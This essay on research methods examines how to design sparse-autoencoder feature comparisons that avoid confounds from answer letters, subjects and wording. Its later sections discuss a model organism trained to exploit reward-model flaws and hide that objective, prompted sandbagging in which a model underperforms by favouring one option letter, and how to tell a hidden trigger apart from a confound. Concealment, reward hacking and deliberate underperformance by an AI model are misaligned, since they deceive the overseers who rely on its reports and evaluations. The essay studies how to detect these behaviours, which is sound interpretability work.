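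The medical SAEs explained 15% to 20% more of the variance than the general SAEs, and their remaining error was harder to predict with a linear function of the activation. A linear function can predict more of the error when the dictionary is missing directions, so the general SAEs seem to have lacked room for some medical directions. As expected, the medical SAEs had features for infectious mononucleosis, taste and femur injuries, while general SAE features on medical text included ones for the word "often" and forms of "get".

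O'Neill and colleagues put every question into the same format, and argue that the SAE therefore doesn't have to learn many features for the structure of the text. That is plausible for the parts of the layout that never change, but the answer letter varies between questions, so some feature's activation has to represent it. Training was also short, at 49 million tokens. Going by Ghosh and colleagues' results, a longer run might replace many of the individual features.

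A narrow corpus also has drawbacks. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (2025) tested how well SAEs for GPT-2 Small separate the meanings of ambiguous words. SAEs trained on the test's own sentences had higher precision but lower recall than those trained on general text.

The effect on letter features has to be inferred from results like these. The medical corpus has about 50 million tokens, or roughly 256 per question. If the gold letters are evenly spread over four options, each letter is the coming answer about once in 1,000 tokens. In a mixed corpus with a share s of exam text, the frequency is about s/1,000. Setting this equal to Templeton and colleagues' threshold gives the share at which a feature for one particular coming answer becomes likely:

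| Live features | Share of exam text needed |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | About 6% |
| 65,536 | About 1.6% |
| 131,072 | About 0.8% |
| 1 million | About 0.1% |

These figures are rough. The threshold comes from single words in a different model, and the formula for savings implies that a strong signal, which the answer letter probably is in the late layers, needs fewer occurrences. Still, the figures suggest that a few per cent of exam text could be enough for a dictionary of ordinary size.

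Below that share, answer letters can still affect a comparison through more general features. In SAEs for Gemma 2, Sun and colleagues found features that promote tokens beginning with C or D. Templeton and colleagues found features for particular positions in a list, regardless of its contents, and these could respond to the third option of any question. The model represents the answer letter whether or not the SAE was trained on exams, so the SAE has to reconstruct it from the features it has learned.

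Removing exam text from the autoencoder's training corpus might make contamination harder to find. A feature that is active only when the answer is "A" is easy to recognise and exclude, but if the same information is spread over a list feature, a capital-letter feature and part of a hesitation feature, each may pass a screen for contamination.

### An experiment on the share of exam text

A direct test would keep the model, layer, SAE type and number of training tokens fixed, and replace 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 50% of general web text with multiple-choice questions. The questions should cover many subjects, with correct answers spread evenly across the letters. Training at least five seeds for each share would show how much of any difference is due to chance. Repeating the series with a larger dictionary would test whether the share of questions needed falls as predicted in the table.

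The experiment also needs versions that separate letters from subjects. In one, the SAE would be trained on the same questions, each followed by a single answer with no letter. In another, all the questions would come from one subject, such as law. If the frequency account is right, the first version should produce subject features without answer-letter features, and the second should produce many narrow features for that subject and fewer for others.

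The researcher would then run every SAE on the same new questions, with each question's answer options in several orders, and count the features whose activation follows the answer letter. The count needs a fixed cut-off, such as a minimum share of a feature's total variation that follows the letter. The percentiles in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' audit wouldn't work because they are relative to each dictionary.

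A version that needs less compute could start from an existing SAE. *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025) describes training a second SAE on a specialized domain to reconstruct what the first one misses. Adding such SAEs for chemistry, Russian and United Nations debates changed performance on general text by less than 1%. Adding one trained on exam questions would show which letter features the original SAE lacked, but not what a single SAE would have lost to make room for them.

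Besides counting letter features, the researcher should measure how much answer letters affect the top of a feature ranking, since that is what matters in practice. To do this, the researcher can use each SAE to look for "uncertainty" features in a contrast set where answer letters are distributed unequally between the groups, then measure how much of the top 100 features' difference between the groups disappears when the letters are balanced. If adding exam text to the training corpus adds letter features to the dictionary but the amount that disappears stays the same, the letter was already affecting the ranking through features labelled as something else.

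## Designing a comparison that keeps the confounds out

An SAE's training corpus affects which letter and subject features it has, but the texts a researcher compares determine whether those features rank at the top. A careful comparison has five steps because no single step deals with every confound.

| Step | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Balance answer letters across the groups | Features for letters | Subject, layout and wording |
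| 2. Compare answers to the same question, or at least within the same subject | Features for subjects | Letters, if only the order of the options changes |
| 3. Test on subjects and formats that played no part in choosing the features | Features that work only where the researcher found them | Confounds that all the subjects and formats share |
| 4. Repeat with free-text answers | Letters and the layout of options | Subject, length and stock phrases |
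| 5. Remove suspect features from the group and recompute its score | The contribution of known suspects | Suspects that nobody has noticed |

### Balancing letters and matching questions

The first step is to balance answer letters and gold letters, as described earlier. This doesn't control for features that respond to subjects such as law or biology, so the second step is to compare a model's answers to the same question with the options in different orders. For example, a model might get a biology question right when the correct option is at A or B, but answer "A" when it is at C or D.

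| Gold letter | Model's answer | Result | Feature for answering "A" | Biology feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Right | 1 | 1 |
| B | B | Right | 0 | 1 |
| C | A | Wrong | 1 | 1 |
| D | A | Wrong | 1 | 1 |

The biology feature averages 1 on both right and wrong answers, so the comparison shows no difference in it. The feature for answering "A" averages 1 on the wrong answers and 0.5 on the right ones, so it still differs. Comparing only the "A" answers removes this difference. The gold letter still differs, because an "A" answer is right only when the gold letter is A. To balance the gold letters, the researcher needs similar questions on which the model answers B, C or D.

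This comparison only works for questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A firm misconception produces a wrong answer however the options are ordered, so the model gives no right answer to compare it with. For these errors, the researcher can match each wrong answer with a right one from the same subject. This removes features that respond to biology in general, but may leave one that responds to genetics if the genetics questions are harder than the other biology questions.

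If the behaviour comes from an instruction, such as telling the model to answer badly, every question can appear once with the instruction and once without it. Both groups then cover the same subjects, but their prompts still differ in wording. Using several versions of the instruction, and giving the other group a neutral instruction of similar length, reduces this confound.

Before looking at any features, the researcher can check the matching by training a simple classifier to tell the groups apart using only surface properties, such as answer letter, subject, length and common words. *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a model saw a test during training, includes this kind of audit, with a placebo as the baseline. In a search for uncertainty features, the placebo could be two random halves of the confident answers. If the classifier separates the real groups much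 better than the placebo groups, the real groups still differ in surface properties that SAE features could pick up.

### Testing on new subjects and formats

For the third step, the researcher chooses features using some subjects and prompt formats, then tests them on others without changing anything. A random split of the questions isn't enough, because both halves would contain the same subjects in similar proportions, and a biology feature would predict errors about equally well in each.

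*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much changing the format of prompts can reveal about linear probes for evaluation awareness, which it tested in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Devbunova trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests of similar length, and then had a language model rewrite the user requests as benchmark questions. She trained a second probe on all four groups in this table, which gives the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation.

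| Prompts | Probe trained on two groups | Probe trained on four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines of dialogue from a test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe detected the layout of a benchmark. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without changing their layout barely affected it. An early version of the rewritten questions accidentally contained some answers, and the probe classified only 55% to 70% of those questions as evaluation, so a flawed control can hide part of a confound.

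The second probe did much better, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts. All the dialogue lines came from one dataset, and one language model wrote all the rewritten questions. The probe may have learned to recognise these sources. Devbunova could have tested for this by holding out a whole source.

Testing on new subjects and formats can't expose a confound present in all of them. If a model defaults to "A" in every subject, a feature that tracks the answer letter will pass this test, which is why balancing comes first.

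### Free-text answers and pruning

Free-text questions have no answer letters or list of options, so a feature that predicts errors only through letters or layout should stop predicting them there. Nourbakhsh and colleagues left errors in free-form answers to future work. Someone also has to grade free-text answers, and the correct and incorrect ones may differ in length or phrasing. A feature that doesn't predict free-text errors may still be more than a letter feature, because the model may make different kinds of errors on multiple-choice and free-text questions.

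The last step is to remove suspect features from the group and recompute its score. In the earlier example of ten "uncertainty" features, the group's average activation rose by 0.24, mostly because of two letter features. Without them, it rose by 0.05. The researcher should compute the new score on texts that weren't used to choose which features to remove, both with and without balanced answer letters. If the rise is much larger on the unbalanced texts, the remaining features still depend on letters.

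*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes an early test of this kind of pruning. Researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They found 67 features that influenced the classifier and read the passages that activated them. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

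| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removing them and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on the combination of gender and profession it handled worst. In the second row, the classifier's predictions match gender only slightly more often than chance, so removing the features eliminated most of its dependence on gender.

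*SAEBench* (2025) includes an automated version, which selects features by their influence on a probe for the unwanted property. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the formula for the score:

score = (A_removed − A_original) / (A_balanced − A_original)

Each A is the accuracy on balanced data of one of three classifiers: the classifier after removal, the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. The manual version above would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) ≈ 0.86. *Aligned Training* (2026) takes a high score as a sign that the SAE has separate features for the unwanted property. If a hesitation feature's direction includes part of the direction for "A", removing the feature would also remove some of the hesitation signal.

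Gender is an easy case because words such as "she" reveal it, and deleting those words from the biographies before training works about as well as removing features. But deleting words can't remove the answer letter a model is about to give.

### Negative controls in a study of concealment

A negative control is a comparison in which the behaviour is absent or shouldn't make a difference. A feature that still separates the groups must be tracking something other than the behaviour. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* follows up an earlier search for concealment features that used several controls.

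Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) introduced the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a model's replies during training, and then trained it to hide this objective. Their data for the last stage include 3,573 pairs of replies. The two replies in each pair answer the same prompt, but one conceals the objective and the other confesses it.

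Hoffend ran the model on each reply without the preceding conversation, averaged the activations over the reply's tokens, and passed the average through an SAE with 65,536 features. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing replies.

In one control, Hoffend used the full conversation instead of the reply alone, and the difference disappeared. This is consistent with a signal in the reply, but any property of the reply would give the same result, because both conversations in a pair share a prompt and including it in the average dilutes the difference. If the reply makes up a tenth of the tokens, the difference in average activation shrinks to about a tenth. The published code also keeps only the first 512 tokens of each text. If the control used the same limit,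 it may have cut off the final reply in long conversations.

A second control used about 57,000 pairs in which one reply exploits the reward model's flaws and the other does not. The concealment features showed no significant difference between the two groups (p > 0.5), so they are unlikely to be responding to whatever generally distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones. However, there is little reason to expect evasive phrases in either group, so a feature that responds to such phrases would pass this control too.

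The third control ran the original Llama model on the same replies, and the follow-up added versions of the model from two intermediate stages of training. The table gives each feature's average activation on concealing replies minus its average on confessing ones.

| Feature | Original model | Trained on documents about the flaws | Trained to exploit them | Trained to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
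| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 57634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The original model had no hidden objective, but feature 53054 already showed half of its final difference, and feature 57634 showed more than its final difference. Both features must respond at least partly to the text. Features 33404 and 6725 depend much more on the later training, but that training may have changed how the model represents certain phrases or subjects without creating a feature for concealment.

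Feature 33404, for example, showed its largest difference after the model was trained on documents about the flaws, before any training to conceal them. Hoffend suggests it might be a crude "hide this" signal, but Sheshadri and colleagues found that the model readily confessed under questioning at this stage. Another possibility is that the documents changed how the model represents text about reward models, which is common in the confessions and rare in the concealing replies.

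Sheshadri and colleagues generated the concealing reply in each pair with an instruction never to mention reward models or studies about AI, so the two groups of replies differ in subject. They also differ in wording. Feature 6725 was most active on phrases such as "As an AI language model", and feature 53054 on openings such as "That's an excellent question". Stock phrases could therefore explain both features. To test this, a researcher would need honest replies that contain these phrases and concealing replies that don't.

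The statistics also need correcting. The write-up of the first analysis describes paired t-tests, which compare the two replies to each prompt, but its published code runs unpaired tests. Hoffend acknowledges in the follow-up that paired tests would be more appropriate. If a feature varies equally in both groups, the two statistics are related by

t_paired = t_unpaired / √(1 − r)

where r is the correlation between a feature's activations on the two replies. With r = 0.3, the paired t is about 20% larger. Replies to the same prompt probably have positively correlated activations, so the unpaired tests may have missed some features. On the other hand, one of the five features listed as examples of the 43, feature 4028, has a p-value of 4.47 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the corrected threshold of about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷.

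With this much data, even small effects can also reach significance. With 3,573 replies in each group, a Cohen's d of about 0.12 passes the correction, and the most significant of the listed features, 6725, has a d of only about 0.27. Chance is unlikely to explain most of the 43 features, but the tests can't distinguish concealment from a change of phrasing.

### What knockoffs control

The Bonferroni correction limits the risk of even one false finding, so it can miss many real ones. A less strict approach limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among the selected features. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, did this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features that have no connection with the labels. The task was to find features related to sentiment in the small model Pythia-70M:

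1. Run the model on 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, keep the 512 with the highest average activation.
2. Generate a knockoff of each feature, with the same pattern of correlations with the other features but without using the labels.
3. Train a classifier on all 1,024 variables and calculate W = |β| − |β̃| for each feature, where β is its coefficient and β̃ is its knockoff's.
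4. Find the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of features with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1, and select the features with W ≥ t.

If a feature adds no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, its score against its knockoff is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance. The threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, which means that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11) / 129 ≈ 0.093.

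Enkhbayar writes that at most 10% of the 129 features are false positives, but the guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so any one list can have more. The guarantee also depends on treating activations as normally distributed, which is a poor description of features that are usually zero. One of the ten highest-scoring features was active on only 5.2% of the sentences. Enkhbayar describes the 75% of features that failed as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can also fail because another one carries the same information.

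Knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about the label once the other features are known, so they don't remove a confound that is built into the labels. If "A" answers are more common in the "uncertain" group than in the "confident" group, a feature for answering "A" adds information about the label, so it is a true discovery by the method's definition.

Knockoffs can remove weaker proxies for a confound. *Rejoinder* (2019), a reply to comments on the use of knockoffs in genetics, argues that testing each genetic variant alongside all the others already accounts for ancestry, because hundreds of thousands of variants together reveal which population a person comes from. Similarly, a feature for capital letters should drop out if a clean feature for answering "A" is also among the candidates. But the clean feature, which can be almost identical to the confound, stays because no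 other feature carries all its information. Genetics has less of this problem because a single variant rarely reveals a person's ancestry.

Li, Sesia and colleagues acknowledge in *Searching for consistent associations with a multi-environment knockoff filter* (2021) that tests like these don't account for unmeasured confounders. They extended the knockoff filter to select only associations that hold in each of several environments. For SAE features, the environments could be subjects. A feature that is always 1 on biology and 0 on law would then fail, because it doesn't vary within either subject.

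Running a separate test in each subject and keeping the features that pass all of them does not control the error rate. Suppose the tests for biology and law each select 100 features, 10 of them false. If the only features on both lists are the 10 that are false in law, every feature kept is an error. The method of Li, Sesia and colleagues avoids this problem, but it would still select a feature that tracks the answer letter if every subject had the same letter imbalance.

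### When the letter is part of the behaviour

The main objection to this filtering is that a letter or a subject can be part of the behaviour itself. For example, in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), Llama-3-8B answered 2,000 ten-option questions under normal instructions and again when told to underperform. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, and it chose E on 51.2% of the questions when underperforming. After Cacioli rotated the options so that every letter had different content, it still chose E on 49.9%.

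In the rotated version, the underperforming model answered 72.1% of questions correctly when the correct answer was at E, but only 4.3% when it was at A. An earlier pilot, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), found the same pattern. When the model was told to do badly, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on physics questions with the correct answer at E. The model seems to underperform mainly by favouring certain letters or positions rather than by working out the correct answer and avoiding it.

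Cacioli used the same questions under both instructions, so the preference for "E" must be an effect of the instruction. Balancing the answer letters in this experiment would remove a large part of the behaviour from the comparison. Even so, "sandbagging" would be the wrong name for a feature that is active whenever the model answers "E", because it would also be active on honest "E" answers. A researcher should report that feature separately from the "sandbagging" group, as part of how this model underperforms.

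The evidence comes from one model, since the other two that Cacioli tested largely did not follow the instruction. Rotating the options does not separate letters from positions, so the preference could be for the letter E or for the fifth place. The preference is only a tendency, because the model gave the same letter before and after rotation on just 37.3% of the questions.

### Separating a trigger from a confound

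Subjects raise the same difficulty. Suppose developers have altered a model and suspect that it now answers badly only on biology questions. If they are right, biology is a trigger, a property of the input that causes the behaviour. If the model answers badly on every subject and the researcher happened to collect most of the bad answers from biology, biology is a confound.

To find out which it is, the researcher can ask the altered model and the original the same biology and law questions. This invented example shows the accuracy in each case.

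| | Original, biology | Altered, biology | Original, law | Altered, law | Extra loss on biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology is a trigger | 80% | 30% | 80% | 80% | 50 points |
| Biology is a confound | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 0 points |

The last column is the loss of accuracy on biology minus the loss on law. A researcher who looked only at the altered model's biology answers would see 30% accuracy in both cases.

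The same design separates features. Suppose that biology is a trigger, and consider one feature for biology and one for answering badly on purpose.

| Feature | Original, biology | Altered, biology | Original, law | Altered, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answering badly on purpose | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Within the altered model, both features separate biology from law perfectly, so they rank equally. Comparing it with the original model shows that the biology feature doesn't change with the behaviour. Both models need the same SAE for this comparison, and the researcher should check that the features still respond to the same texts after the alteration.

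The biology feature may still trigger the behaviour, even though it doesn't belong in a group called "underperformance". The researcher can test this by ablating it in both models. If the altered model's accuracy on biology returns to 80% and the original's stays at 80%, the altered model was using the feature as a trigger. If the original model's accuracy falls, the feature probably supports knowledge that the model needs to answer. If nothing changes, the altered model may detect biology through other features.

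Recovery after ablation would also rule out the simpler explanation that the alteration erased the model's knowledge of biology. Erasure would produce the same 50-point loss, but ablating a feature wouldn't restore the knowledge.

If the original model isn't available, the researcher can look for an instruction that stops the altered model from answering badly, and use the altered model with that instruction in place of the original. If there is no such instruction and the model answers badly on every biology question but no others, the bad answers and the subject always occur together, so no comparison of activations can separate their features.
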